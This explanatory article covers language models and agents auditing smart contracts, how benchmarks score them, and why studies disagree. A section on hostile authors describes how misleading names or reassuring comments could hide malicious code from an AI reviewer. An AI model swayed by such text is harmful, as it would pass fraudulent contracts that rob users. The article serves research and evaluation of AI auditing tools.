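# Language models as auditors of smart contracts

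## Smart contracts, security audits and how a language model reviews code

A smart contract is a program, stored on a blockchain, that holds and moves assets according to its code. A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly, without a bank as intermediary. Platforms such as Ethereum store programs in that record alongside payments. After a developer deploys a contract, anyone can call its public functions, which may lend, trade or pay out assets. A protocol is a set of contracts that together provide one financial service. Lending, trading and similar services make up decentralised finance, or DeFi.

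Developers usually pay someone to look for flaws before a contract goes live. People have done most of that work, with help from conventional software tools, but language models (the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) now do some of it. How well they do it is disputed, partly because the human audits they are measured against vary in quality.

### Public code and final payments

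Every computer that runs a contract needs a copy of it, so anyone can read the compiled code. Most protocols also publish the source code, the version written for people to read, because users want to see what will handle their money. Xiao, Killian and colleagues tested AI agents on smart contracts in a project with the AI company Anthropic. In their sample, only 23,500 of 39,000 recently deployed tokens that traded on Binance Smart Chain in September 2025 had verified source code on the chain's public explorer, although they describe all smart contract source code as public.

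Attackers can study the same code as honest reviewers for as long as they like and rehearse a theft on a private copy of the blockchain. A successful theft pays out immediately and is hard to undo. Vella, Cinà and colleagues, in *Vulnerability Assessment of LLM-Generated Smart Contracts in Ethereum*, describe the blockchain as an immutable ledger, and there is no bank to recall a payment. Chowdhary (2026), in *Audited three times, exploited anyway*, adds that the industry has no standing mechanism to reverse a theft after the funds have moved. Developers can't always repair the program either, because some contracts can't be changed after deployment. Others let the holder of a special key replace the code, which makes a fix possible but gives control of the funds to anyone who steals the key.

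### Audits, contests, bounties and static analysers

An audit is a review of a defined body of code that aims to find all its serious flaws and to judge whether it is ready to deploy. CertiK's *Autheo Smart Contract* (2026) is a fairly ordinary example. Autheo, a company with its own blockchain and a token called THEO, hired the audit firm CertiK to check a single contract that releases reserved tokens on a schedule. The auditors recorded the exact version of the code, read it by hand, ran static analysis and sent preliminary comments in June 2026. Autheo answered each of the seven findings, sometimes by changing the code, and CertiK checked the changes before it issued a final report on 17 July. CertiK rated six findings minor or informational, and the seventh concerned the wide powers of the contract's administrators.

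One of the minor findings shows that an audit depends on knowing what the developers intended. CertiK reported that token holders had to wait a day longer for their first payment than the documentation stated. Autheo replied that it had intended the delay, and it corrected a misleading comment in the source code. CertiK marked the issue as resolved.

In an audit contest, many independent reviewers examine the same code for a fixed period, and the organisers pay those who report valid flaws. Judges decide which reports are valid. Reviewers who find the same flaw usually split the reward.

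A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay anyone who reports a flaw, most often in code that already holds money, with larger sums for worse flaws. An audit firm earns its fee whether or not it finds anything, and in return it reviews everything in scope and gives an opinion on the whole. A bounty hunter is paid only for reporting flaws, has no duty to cover any particular file and can stop after one good find. If a bounty programme receives no reports, the code may be sound, or nobody skilled may have looked. A language model that finds an occasional valuable bug across thousands of contracts could earn bounties and still be a poor auditor of any one of them. OpenZeppelin (2026), another audit firm, uses audits, contests and bounty platforms as separate sources for its yearly review of notable bugs.

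A static analyser is a conventional tool that checks code against programmed rules without running it. Slither, a widely used example, translates a contract into a simplified form and searches it for patterns that its developers have marked as dangerous. Mythril uses a more computationally demanding method called symbolic execution, which treats the inputs as unknowns and works out which paths through the compiled program they could trigger. Vella and colleagues ran both tools on contracts written by two language models, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-Coder. They had to cap Mythril at 20 minutes per contract. Slither was quicker, but more than 80% of its reports concerned code quality or running costs rather than security. Contracts with at least one report had about seven on average, and about one after the researchers excluded those categories.

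### Known patterns and faulty rules

Static analysers do best on flaws that take the same form in many contracts. The simplest is missing access control. A function that withdraws the contract's funds should check that the caller is the owner. If the developer leaves out that check, anyone can withdraw all the funds.

A contract is open to reentrancy if, for example, it sends a customer 10 coins before lowering the customer's recorded balance. If the customer is itself a contract, receiving the coins can trigger its code, which can request another withdrawal while the old balance still stands. Updating the balance before paying prevents this. Mythril gave 194 warnings in the tests by Vella and colleagues, and 117 of them were for reentrancy.

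Overflow happens when the result of a calculation exceeds the largest number the computer can store and wraps round to a small or negative one. CertiK's *Autheo* (2026), a separate audit of the company's blockchain software, describes a case in the rule for replacing a pending transaction with one that offers a higher fee. A very large fee could push the required minimum below zero, and any replacement would then pass. Recent versions of Solidity, the main language for Ethereum contracts, stop most overflows automatically.

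Flaws in business logic have no recognizable pattern in the code, because the code correctly implements a rule that is itself wrong. For example, a savings pool might share out a monthly reward in proportion to balances on the last day of the month. If long-standing customers hold 100,000 coins in total, a newcomer can deposit 900,000 on the last afternoon, collect 90% of the reward and leave the next morning. The code has all the right permission checks and its arithmetic is correct. To see the flaw, a reviewer has to know that the reward was meant for people who stayed all month, which may be in the documentation, known only to the developers, or not recorded anywhere. Language models attracted interest as auditors largely because they can read comments and documentation along with the code, and compare what a function does with what someone said it was for.

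### How a language model audits a repository

The simplest method is to paste a contract into a chatbot and ask what is wrong with it. More capable systems use an agent, a language model that works in steps with tools such as file search, a compiler and tests. The software that supplies the model's tools, instructions and sequence of steps is called the scaffold. Two systems with the same model but different scaffolds can perform quite differently, so any result measures the model and scaffold together.

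The agent begins by reading the repository, the folder that holds the project's code. It lists the files, opens the contracts and their documentation, and works out which functions move money, who may call them and which outside contracts they rely on. A large protocol may not fit into what the model can take in at once, so the agent or the scaffold has to choose what to read closely. The agent can't find a flaw in a file it never opens. Xiao and colleagues saved their agents some of this work by having the scaffold fetch the target contract's source code, token balances and current settings and put them into the model's instructions.

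Next the model lists possible flaws. Some scaffolds have it check each function against a list of known patterns. Others have it write down rules that should always hold, such as that no customer can withdraw more than they deposited, and then look for a sequence of calls that breaks one. The model's output varies from run to run, so developers often repeat this step and pool the results, which tends to increase both the number of real flaws found and the number of false reports.

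Many of these candidate flaws are false positives, so the agent has to check them. It may recheck the code for a safeguard it overlooked, or ask a second model to refute the candidate. It can also try to trigger the flaw.

The next step is to rank the remaining findings by importance. Audit firms rate a flaw by how much harm it could do and how easily someone could exploit it. Halborn, another audit firm that has worked for Autheo, uses these judgements to score flaws from 0 to 10, with 9 and above as critical. An agent can apply a similar scale, though its ratings depend on guesses about how people will use the contract. Finally, the agent merges duplicates and writes the report, normally giving a location, an explanation and a suggested fix for each flaw. A person still has to read the report and decide what to do.

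An agent's finding is more reliable if the agent has confirmed it by running a test than if it has only argued for it in text. For example, an agent might argue that a caller can withdraw twice because a function pays before it updates the balance. This is persuasive, but false if a lock elsewhere in the project blocks the second call. A test can check this by making the call. In the system of Xiao and colleagues, the agent worked on a private copy of a real blockchain as it stood at a chosen moment, where it could compile contracts, send transactions and revise its attempts for up to an hour. The researchers then ran the agent's final script themselves and counted a success only if the agent's balance had grown by at least 0.1 units of the chain's own coin, a threshold they set to exclude trivial trading gains.

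Tests have limits. A careless test may give the attacker powers that no outsider has, and so confirm a flaw that nobody could exploit. A test that requires a minimum profit misses flaws that freeze customers' money without enriching anyone. A failed attempt proves little, because the agent may not be skilled enough to trigger a real flaw. Human auditors do not always run tests either. In CertiK's audit of the Autheo blockchain, the "Proof of Concept" section of several findings just quotes the faulty lines and adds a sentence or two of reasoning. The report lists manual review as its only method, but one finding mentions "the aiflow set", which may mean that an AI tool contributed.

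### Recall, precision and rare flaws

Scoring a reviewer requires a ground truth, which is a list of the actual flaws in the code. Recall is the share of those flaws that the reviewer finds. Precision is the share of the reviewer's findings that are real flaws; the rest are false alarms. A reviewer who reports every line as dangerous has perfect recall but almost no precision. If the code has ten flaws and a reviewer reports only the one they are certain of, precision is perfect but recall is 10%.

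How the two relate depends on how common flaws are. Take an invented contract with 100 functions, 3 of them flawed, and a tool that flags 60% of flawed functions and 5% of sound ones. It will report, on average,

- 3 × 0.60 = 1.8 real flaws, and
- 97 × 0.05 = 4.85 false alarms.

Precision is 1.8 / (1.8 + 4.85), or about 27%. About 73% of the tool's reports are therefore wrong, even though it wrongly flags only 5% of sound functions. A developer who works through the reports encounters the 73% error rate.

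The same tool looks better or worse as the code changes under it:

| Flawed functions in 100 | Real flaws reported | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 18 | 3.5 | 84% |
| 3 | 1.8 | 4.85 | 27% |
| 1 | 0.6 | 4.95 | 11% |

A test set full of known bugs resembles the top row, while mature code that has been through several audits resembles the bottom row, so precision on the test set is a poor predictor of precision on a protocol that is about to launch. In the 3-in-100 case, cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise precision to about 65%, while perfect recall at the old false-alarm rate would raise it only to 38%. Real audits are more complicated because a flaw may lie in the interaction of several functions, and one function may receive several reports.

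### What human auditors missed at Balancer and THEO

Human auditors also miss bugs, sometimes simple ones. Zellic (2025) recalls that in 2021 major firms constantly missed obvious bugs such as missing access control and reentrancy, though Zellic sells audits and an AI auditor and so has an interest in the claim. Two later losses are better documented in public.

Balancer is a protocol for trading tokens against shared pools of funds. On 3 November 2025, attackers drained some of the pools in its second version. Bloomberg's *Hack Drains Over $100 Million From Crypto Protocol Balancer* (2025) reported an early estimate of $128 million that day. According to AMBCrypto's *Balancer recovers $45.7M after $121M hack*, Balancer's post-mortem put the theft at $121.1 million, of which emergency measures and friendly hackers protected or recovered $45.7 million. BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident*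 (2026) puts the total at over $125 million, including losses from other projects' copies of the code.

The cause was rounding. Contracts calculate in whole numbers and drop the remainder, so careful developers make sure the rounding favours the pool. One Balancer function always rounded down, even where that made a trader pay slightly too little. With an exchange rate of 1.058, a trade of 17 of the smallest units should count as just under 18, but the function counted it as 17. Nobody would notice an error of one unit on a trade of ordinary size, but the attackers found conditions in which it mattered and exploited it repeatedly. The developers had written in a comment beside the function that the effect should be minimal. In an earlier version of the comment, they added that there was no error unless later code replaced a certain related function, which it did.

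Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), writing for OpenZeppelin, count four firms that reviewed this version of Balancer, each with a different scope. Three of the firms published accounts within days of the theft, which together describe at least seven reviews in 2021 and 2022. OpenZeppelin did two of them, both in 2021. Neither covered the vulnerable type of pool, which Balancer's developers added to the repository on 20 September 2021, ten days after the second audit ended.

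Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) reports that in October 2021 the firm's auditors found the same rounding flaw in a different type of pool from those later drained. They could not tell whether anyone could exploit it there, so they filed it as "undetermined severity" and advised testing all rounding thoroughly. They argued the finding in writing, and no one turned it into a working demonstration. In September 2022 they reviewed the pools that attackers later drained, but the agreed scope left out the library with the underlying mathematics.

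Certora, which specialises in mathematical proofs about code, did have these stable pools in scope in 2022. In *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025), it concedes that its proofs were sound but too weak. They established, for instance, that nobody could create new pool shares without adding assets, but they did not constrain the rounding of individual trades. A rule that swapping one token for another and back must never yield a profit would have caught the flaw. All these firms had reputations to protect when they wrote, but their accounts still rule out the explanation that nobody had looked at the right code. The flaw survived for four years even though Balancer also ran bug bounties.

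Less is known about the THEO attack. On 12 October 2026 an attacker created THEO tokens without authority and sold some of them, and the price fell by 92% within a day. Chowdhary reported that the attacker took about $1.76 million and that three firms, Halborn, CertiK and Avelar Labs, had audited the project. *Autheo THEO, 베이스서 담보 없이 1,900만 개 찍혀 하루 92% 폭락* (채, 2026) reported a security firm's count of 19 million new tokens and a researcher's claim of 119 million. Suspicion first fell on a bridge, the software that moves tokens between blockchains. In an update of 20 October, the company instead blamed its own blockchain's check on assets arriving through IBC, a standard for passing tokens and messages between chains (Autheo, 2026). It said that about 219 million tokens had been created and 28 million sold, and promised a technical post-mortem. If the company's account is right, the fault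 lay in the blockchain's own software, so this was not strictly a smart-contract failure.

It is not established whether any audit covered the faulty code. Halborn's engineers examined Autheo's chain module for about ten days in January 2025, reported two informational findings and recommended a new assessment within six months or after any material change. CertiK's May 2026 audit produced 51 findings, none critical. It covered only the changes Autheo had made in adapting the code of Cronos, an existing blockchain, and assumed that the standard IBC modules were correct. Some of the changed files handled IBC transfers, and one of the major findings was that outsiders could block them. In its update, Autheo named the mechanism that failed but not the file, so the flaw could have been inside or outside the code CertiK reviewed.

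The audit firm Dedaub has also published figures on bugs that its own auditors missed, and the lending protocol Moonwell lost money to a pricing error that both human and AI reviewers had missed. Such misses distort the scoring of AI tools, because tests very often use a list of human auditors' findings as the ground truth. A test built from Balancer's 2022 audits that counted only bugs rated critical, high or medium would have left out the rounding flaw, because its severity was undetermined. A model that reported the flaw would then have been marked as raising a false alarm.

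## Controlled tests against static analysers

Language models and static analysers can both check a contract in minutes at little cost, so researchers have often compared them, mostly on code with known flaws. The results range from excellent to useless, sometimes for the same tool, and much of the variation comes from how the tests were designed.

### How a static analyser reaches a warning

Slither converts a contract into a simplified form that records which functions call which others, which variables each one reads and changes, and in what order. Each of its rules describes a suspicious pattern. The reentrancy rule, for example, matches a payment that comes before the balance update. If a function matches a rule, Slither prints a warning with the line number.

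A static analyser's rules can only refer to what is in the code, which usually doesn't include the designers' intention. *GPTScan* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a project that paid rewards according to how many tokens each user held. Its transfer function should have settled both users' rewards before moving the tokens, but it moved the tokens first, so a user could claim rewards that belonged to others. An analyser can easily establish the order of the two statements, but it can't tell that one of them settles rewards, or that the order matters, unless someone has written a rule about it.

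Missing context also produces false alarms. Sun and colleagues ran Slither on 388 projects and received 13,144 warnings. Slither had rules for only one type of flaw in their study, the transfer of other people's tokens without permission. Of the warnings, 146 were of this type, and all 146 were false. Often another function had already checked the permission before calling the flagged one.

### Thefts that automatic tools could have prevented

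In *Smart Contract and DeFi Security Tools*, Chaliasos, Charalambous and colleagues (2023) collected 127 attacks on DeFi protocols, with total losses of $2.3 billion, and ran five automatic tools on the exploited contracts. The tools were Slither, Mythril, Solhint (a style checker), Oyente (an older academic tool) and ConFuzzius, which tries large numbers of generated inputs. Each tool had up to an hour per contract.

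Only 32 of the attacks exploited a kind of flaw that at least one of the tools was built to find. The tools found the flaw in 11 of those, all of which involved reentrancy. These 11 made up just under 9% of all the attacks (the paper rounds this down to 8%) and accounted for $149 million of the losses. Slither found all 11, Mythril found one and the other three tools found none.

For reentrancy alone, 11 out of 13 was a good result. But the tools could not look for the two largest groups of attacks, the 42 that exploited a missing check or missing logic and the 29 that manipulated a price the contract relied on. Most of the tools did have rules for arithmetic overflow, which caused none of the 127 attacks.

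These figures probably understate the tools' value. The set contains only contracts that attackers robbed, so it leaves out flaws that developers caught with Slither and fixed before launch. Other tools check rules that a person writes for one project, as Certora's did for Balancer, so they do not have to infer what the code is meant to do. Chaliasos and colleagues estimated that such tools might have prevented 47 of the attacks, but did not test this.

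They also surveyed 22 auditors and 27 developers. About half of the auditors found security tools helpful, and 38% did not. Three-quarters of them spent no more than a fifth of their working time on the tools. The auditors cared more about false alarms than about missed flaws, because they had to sort through the reports, while the developers cared more about missed flaws.

### Early ChatGPT results and GPTScan

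Early tests of ChatGPT gave high recall and low precision. In *When ChatGPT Meets Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's models 142 contracts, about 100 lines long on average, and asked about nine well-known types of flaw. GPT-4 had an average recall of 88.2% and an average precision of 22.6%, compared with 51.4% and 19.7% for the older GPT-3.5.

Chen and colleagues reviewed 375 of GPT-4's false alarms by hand. In about half of them, the model had misinterpreted what a variable or function did. For example, it flagged a possible overflow in a sum of real money, although far too little money exists to cause one. In another third, it flagged the absence of a standard safeguard in code that didn't need one. Answers also varied between runs. When the researchers asked the same question five times about each of 50 contracts, only 29 contracts got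 the same result every time.

To compare ChatGPT with 14 conventional tools, they used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 combines precision and recall into one score that is closer to the lower of the two. A tool with 90% recall and 10% precision has an F1 of only 18%, though the ordinary average is 50%. ChatGPT had a higher F1 than the conventional tools on four of seven types of flaw and a lower one on three. On two of those four, it scored only 16% and 13%, and the conventional tools scored even lower.

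GPTScan, built by Sun and colleagues, combined a model with a static analyser. The researchers chose ten types of logic flaw and described each in terms of what the code does. GPT-3.5 picked out functions that matched a description and named the relevant variables or statements, for example the one that settles rewards. The static analyser then checked details of the code, such as which statement came first. On a set of 72 large projects, this check removed 426 of 647 candidates, and three of those removed were real flaws. GPTScan found 40 of the 48 known flaws in those projects and raised 30 false alarms, for an F1 of 67.8%. An earlier attempt by other researchers to detect flaws with GPT-4 alone had a precision of about 4%.

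### Fifteen models on paired contracts

*Benchmarking LLM-Based Static Analysis for Secure Smart Contract Development* (Susan, Arusoaie and Lucanu, May 2026) tests 15 models on 88 pairs of example contracts. In each pair, one contract has a particular defect and the other is almost identical but lacks it. A model that reports the defect in both has failed to distinguish them, even if its recall is high. The pairs cover 49 types of defect, from reentrancy and unprotected withdrawals to dead code and needlessly expensive loops.

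The models came from DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI, OpenAI and Alibaba. The researchers excluded models costing more than $5 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), which ruled out flagship models such as Claude 4.5 Opus. Three of the models ran both over the internet and, in compressed form, on a laptop, so there are 18 sets of results.

The researchers used two prompts. In the short one, they told the model to act as a senior auditor and analyse the contract. In the longer one, they told it to write down the rules that must always hold, look for sequences of transactions that break them, and report only realistic risks. They also tried both prompts with Slither's report attached, and in that version of the longer prompt they told the model to try to disprove Slither's findings.

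In the original contracts, the names often gave the defect away. The researchers ran the short prompt on these files once and replaced the telling names for everything else. Averaging the counts they published over all 18 sets gives the following results:

| Names in the code | Prompt | Slither's report | Recall | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Short | No | 52% | 29% | 0.62 |
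| Replaced | Short | No | 31% | 23% | 0.54 |
| Replaced | Long | No | 23% | 16% | 0.53 |
| Replaced | Short | Yes | 38% | 24% | 0.57 |
| Replaced | Long | Yes | 29% | 14% | 0.58 |

The false-alarm rate is the share of sound twins in which the model reported the defect that the twin lacks. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of sound twins that the model passed, so random guessing would score 0.5. Without the revealing names, most of the models scored only slightly above 0.5.

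The first two rows differ only in the names. Grok 4.1 Fast in its reasoning mode performed best on the original files, finding 60 of the 88 defects, but found only 38 after the renaming, while its false alarms rose from 21 to 24. Recall fell in all 18 sets. Susan and colleagues call this lexical bias, meaning that the models had been relying partly on words rather than on what the code does. Some of the drop may instead reflect the loss of legitimate information about what a function is for, and a human auditor would probably do worse without the names too. The study had no human comparison, so it can't separate the two effects.

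The longer prompt reduced false alarms and recall by similar amounts, so balanced accuracy hardly changed. Part of the fall in recall may come from the prompt's instruction to report only realistic risks to funds, availability or administration. A model that followed this instruction would omit dead code and expensive loops, which the benchmark would count as misses.

Slither's report helped a little with either prompt, but the models tended to copy it. With the short prompt, the number of findings by one Qwen model that matched Slither's rose by 354%. The longer prompt told models to challenge the report, but matching findings by a small DeepSeek model still rose by 276%, and the researchers found that many models used the extra reasoning steps to justify Slither's warnings. The researchers don't report Slither's own results on the same pairs, so the study can't show whether a model with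 Slither's report does better than Slither alone.

The scores are also imprecise. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B was scored as missing 81 of 88 defects with the longer prompt, but it had returned output in the wrong format for 136 of the 176 contracts. A program sorted the findings by type and agreed with manual sorting 92% of the time, so small differences between rows may not be meaningful. The false-alarm rate also excludes reports of defects other than the one being tested. On the renamed files, DeepSeek Chat with the short prompt produced 831 findings across 176 contracts, all of which a developer would have had to read, and only 65 of the contracts had a finding that matched the tested defect.

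The paper also concludes that compressed local models do worse than the same models online, which matters to clients who can't send private code to another company. Its tables are less clear, because two of the three models tested both ways found more defects on the laptop than online when given the short prompt and no Slither report.

### When the author of the code is hostile

Honest developers use names and comments to explain their code. But some developers intend to rob their users, for example by selling a token whose contract lets them take the buyers' money, and they could choose names that mislead a reviewer who relies on them. The benchmark showed that names influence the models, but it included no deliberately deceptive code, so it did not measure how easily someone could exploit this.

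Chen and colleagues had already warned that a dishonest developer could use reassuring comments to hide malicious code from a model. Comments caused only 11 of the 375 false alarms the team examined, but the developers of those contracts had no particular reason to mislead anyone. A sincere comment can also be wrong, as the one beside Balancer's rounding function was.

Static analysers are less exposed to this, though not immune, because most of their rules concern structure. Sun and colleagues found that MScan, a commercial scanner, recognised price manipulation partly by looking for specific function and variable names. It caught 7 of 12 cases in a set of past attacks and missed variants that didn't fit its patterns. Tests that execute the code avoid the problem because a function's name doesn't affect what its code does, but none of the 15 models in the benchmark could run such tests.

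### Eighty real protocols

Small example contracts leave out most of what makes an audit difficult. *An Effective and Cost-Efficient Agentic Framework for Ethereum Smart Contract Auditing* (Hu, Chan and colleagues, January 2026) reports a test on 80 real protocols. Twenty had suffered the most expensive attacks since June 2025, and 30 came from the collection of past exploits that Xiao and colleagues used for their agents. The other 30 were the projects with the largest rewards in audit contests on the platform Sherlock since the start of 2025.

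The researchers ran three existing tools that use language models: GPTScan, LLMSmartAudit, in which several agents divide up the work, and Hound, an open-source auditing agent. They summed up the tools as having either an F1 score below 0.02 or a false-positive rate above 97%. On the contest projects, in fact, all three had an F1 below 0.02, and two of them also had the high false-positive rate. The table compares them with Heimdallr, the researchers' own system, running on different models:

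| System | Recall | Precision | F1 | Cost per 10,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTScan | 1.4% | 2.5% | 0.018 | $8.25 |
| LLMSmartAudit | 31.4% | 1.0% | 0.019 | $1.26 |
| Hound | 0.6% | 19.8% | 0.012 | $9.60 |
| Heimdallr with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.9% | 52.6% | 0.63 | $2.31 |
| Heimdallr with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.0% | 68.2% | 0.62 | $0.59 |
| Heimdallr with GPT-OSS 120B | 34.8% | 63.4% | 0.45 | Ran locally |

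LLMSmartAudit found nearly a third of the flaws, but about 99% of its reports were false. Hound reported so little that it missed almost all of the flaws.

Heimdallr is a scaffold with three stages. It first divides the project into groups of contracts whose functions depend on each other, so that the model reads related code together. An auditing stage then lists possible flaws using a library of past attacks. This stage also tells the model to assume hostile conditions, such as an attacker with almost unlimited borrowed money, and passes delicate calculations to a mathematical solver. Finally, a verifier looks for safeguards elsewhere in the project, merges duplicates and discards findings that depend on a dishonest administrator or a failure of outside infrastructure.

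The verifier accounts for much of the improvement in precision. Without it, Heimdallr with Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a recall of 92.5%, the detection rate given in the paper's abstract, but a precision of only 23.2% and an F1 score of 0.37. About 8% of the real flaws that the verifier wrongly rejected were high severity, and none were critical.

Hu and colleagues designed both Heimdallr and the test, and some of their choices favoured their system. When it reported a finding that was not in a contest's final report, they checked it by hand and counted it as correct if it was valid. They describe no such check for the other tools. They also keep Heimdallr's code private because of the risk of misuse, which makes the results harder to reproduce, though they offer access on request.

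Heimdallr's results on the exploited protocols are less convincing. The researchers report that it detected 86.7% of the flaws, against 5.5% to 20% for the three existing tools and 51.1% for the agents of Xiao and colleagues. They attribute its lead over those agents to its scaffold. But those agents had to carry out a profitable attack in a simulation, while Heimdallr only had to name the right type of flaw or the right place in the code, as judged by a language model.

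The results may also be contaminated. The researchers chose the 20 recent attacks from June 2025 onwards to keep them out of the models' training data, but Heimdallr also draws on a library of published attack reports. If a contract derives from a known protocol, it can search the web for recent incidents involving that protocol. The paper describes no step that kept reports of the test incidents out of either source. One of Heimdallr's successes was the Balancer rounding flaw, which security firms had by then explained in detail.

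### A small comparison that conventional tools won

*Evaluating LLM-Assisted Workflows for Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection Versus Traditional Analysis Tools*, Vujcec's master's project at South East Technological University in Ireland, compared three workflows on 52 contracts, 50 with a known flaw and two without. One workflow used Slither, Mythril and the testing tool Foundry, another used the small model GPT-4.1-mini, and the third combined them. Each had 12 minutes per contract.

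The conventional tools found 34 of the 50 flaws with nine false alarms, for an F1 of 0.731. They did best on reentrancy and on failures to check whether a payment had gone through, and worst on access control and denial of service. The best combined run scored higher, at 0.889, but completed only about a third of the contracts. Vujcec therefore treated the conventional result as the only dependable one and recommended using models to explain and sort the tools' findings.

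The test included only two sound contracts, so it gives almost no information about how often either approach would raise a false alarm in good code. The model was small, its answers were tightly limited in length, and only one person judged how useful they were. The result is fair evidence that a cheap model in an unreliable workflow does worse than free tools on textbook flaws, but it supports few broader conclusions.

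### Why the studies disagree

GPTScan's recall depended heavily on which flaws were counted. It was 83% in its makers' test, which counted only the ten types of flaw that GPTScan looks for, and 1.4% in the test by Hu and colleagues, which counted everything that contest judges had accepted. The choice of flaws also affects the results of conventional tools. Vujcec tested them on textbook mistakes, which their rules cover, but most of the attacks studied by Chaliasos and colleagues involved flaws for which the tools have no rules.

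Newer models do better, mainly on recall. With the same scaffold and contest projects, Heimdallr found 35% of the flaws with GPT-OSS 120B and 79% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but precision fell from 63% to 53%. All these models are a generation or more behind the agents of late 2026, some of which other researchers have tested by repeating professional audits.

Larger projects are harder to audit. A 100-line contract fits easily into one prompt and leaves little code to search for the flaw. The large projects in GPTScan's own test averaged 36 files each, and a safeguard in one file may cancel an apparent flaw in another. GPTScan's precision was 91% on token contracts with about two files each and 57% on the large projects.

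The two studies also define the false-positive rate differently. Susan and colleagues use it for the share of sound contracts that a model wrongly flagged, while Hu and colleagues use it for the share of all reports that were false, which is 100% minus precision. The first study's 23% average for renamed contracts becomes 43% under the second definition, and that still excludes all the unrelated findings that the benchmark ignored.

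F1 can mislead too, because it doesn't count sound code correctly identified as sound. In *On the Shoulders of Giants*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested four older models on 386 samples from contest reports. GPT-4o scored an F1 of 0.893 for deciding whether code was flawed. But the published figures imply that about 90% of the samples were flawed, so a program that always answered "flawed" would have scored about 0.95. When asked to rate each flaw's severity, none of the models scored much above 0.30, and they often rated minor problems as serious.

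## EVMbench and two independent reviews of it

On 18 February 2026, OpenAI and the cryptocurrency investment firm Paradigm released EVMbench, a public test of how well AI agents find, fix and exploit flaws in smart contracts. The security firm OtterSec also contributed. The test is named after the Ethereum Virtual Machine, the software that runs Ethereum's contracts. At launch, the best agent found 45.6% of the flaws. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI had released two weeks earlier, exploited 72.2% of a smaller set. Writing for Paradigm in *EVMbench*, Yukseloglu (2026) said the top models had exploited less than 20% of the critical bugs when the project began. He expected agents to do a growing share of audits.

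Two critical reviews followed within about a month. OpenZeppelin examined part of EVMbench's list of flaws and rejected some entries. Researchers from Zhejiang University and BlockSec repeated the tests with more agents, then tried some of those agents on recent thefts. OpenZeppelin and BlockSec sell security services, so they have an interest in showing that AI can't yet replace human auditors, but they published enough detail for others to check their claims.

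### How a model judge scores a report

At launch, EVMbench contained 120 flaws from 40 code repositories. Most came from audit contests on the platform Code4rena, and a few from security reviews of Tempo, a blockchain for payments. All were rated high severity and could cause someone to lose money. In Detect mode, the agent writes an audit report. In Patch mode, it repairs the code without breaking anything else. In Exploit mode, it attacks copies of the contracts on a private blockchain, and a program checks how much money it took.

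Detect is the mode closest to an audit. The agent works alone in a sealed environment with no internet access, looks only for flaws that could cause a loss of funds, and submits one report after a single run. A language model then judges the report. Nethermind's *AuditAgent on EVMBench* (2026), in which the audit firm reports a recall of 67% for its own tool, describes the judging procedure. For each known flaw, the judge receives the agent's whole report and a description of the flaw, and answers yes or no to whether the report contains it. The two descriptions match only if they concern the same underlying mistake in the same code path and the same fix would resolve both. Differences in terminology don't matter.

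Suppose a repository has four listed flaws and an agent reports 20 findings, three of which match. The judge answers yes to three of its four questions, so the agent's recall is 75%. The other 17 findings don't affect the score. An agent that submitted only the three matching findings would get the same score, as would one that submitted 200 findings including those three. An agent can therefore report every possible flaw without lowering its score, and doing so may raise it. As Nethermind points out, a noisy tool with 70% recall would rank above a much quieter one with 65%.

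Some of an agent's extra findings may be real flaws that the contest reviewers missed or rated below high severity. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) acknowledges that the benchmark's makers have no reliable way to tell such flaws from false alarms. Precision on EVMbench is therefore unknown, and calculating it would require checking the extra findings by hand.

GPT-5, the model EVMbench uses as its judge, seems fairly accurate. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026), the study from Zhejiang University and BlockSec, tested it with altered copies of the correct answers. GPT-5 accepted all 120 copies that differed only in minor details. It wrongly accepted 3 of 120 that no longer described the right flaw, and 4 of 120 wrong ones that opened by claiming to match the correct answer. Two newer models made only one mistake in each group. However, GPT-5 had also written the altered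 copies. The copies were also either clearly right or clearly wrong, so the test gives less information about the vague or half-right findings that agents often produce.

### Twenty-six configurations on the same flaws

EVMbench tested 14 configurations and nearly always ran a model in its own developer's scaffold, so its scores can't separate the model's effect from the scaffold's. Peng and colleagues therefore tested 26 configurations, each combining a model, a scaffold and a reasoning-effort setting, which limits how much the model may reason before it responds. The three scaffolds were Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and the open-source OpenCode. The models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company Z.ai.

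They ran the tests between 28 February and 8 March 2026, with the same flaws and the same judge as the original. Most configurations had only one run. The table gives a selection of the results:

| Model | Scaffold | Flaws found, of 120 | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 57 | 47.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with custom tools | OpenCode | 45 | 37.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | OpenCode | 43 | 35.8% |
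| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Code | 37 | 30.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 35 | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.2, high effort | Codex CLI | 34 | 28.3% |
| GLM-5 | OpenCode | 25 | 20.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | OpenCode | 20 | 16.7% |

The best recall was 47.5%, close to the 45.6% reported in the EVMbench paper. All these models date from February 2026 or earlier, and newer ones have surpassed them.

OpenCode outscored the model developer's own scaffold in five of six comparisons with the same model, by 1.7 to 5 percentage points. Five points is six flaws, enough to move a configuration several places in the ranking, but each configuration was run only once, so it is unclear whether the advantage would recur. Some runs timed out, and the score counts unfinished repositories as misses. Claude Opus 4.5 still scored higher in OpenCode, where it completed 35 of the 40 repositories, than in Claude Code, where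 it completed 38.

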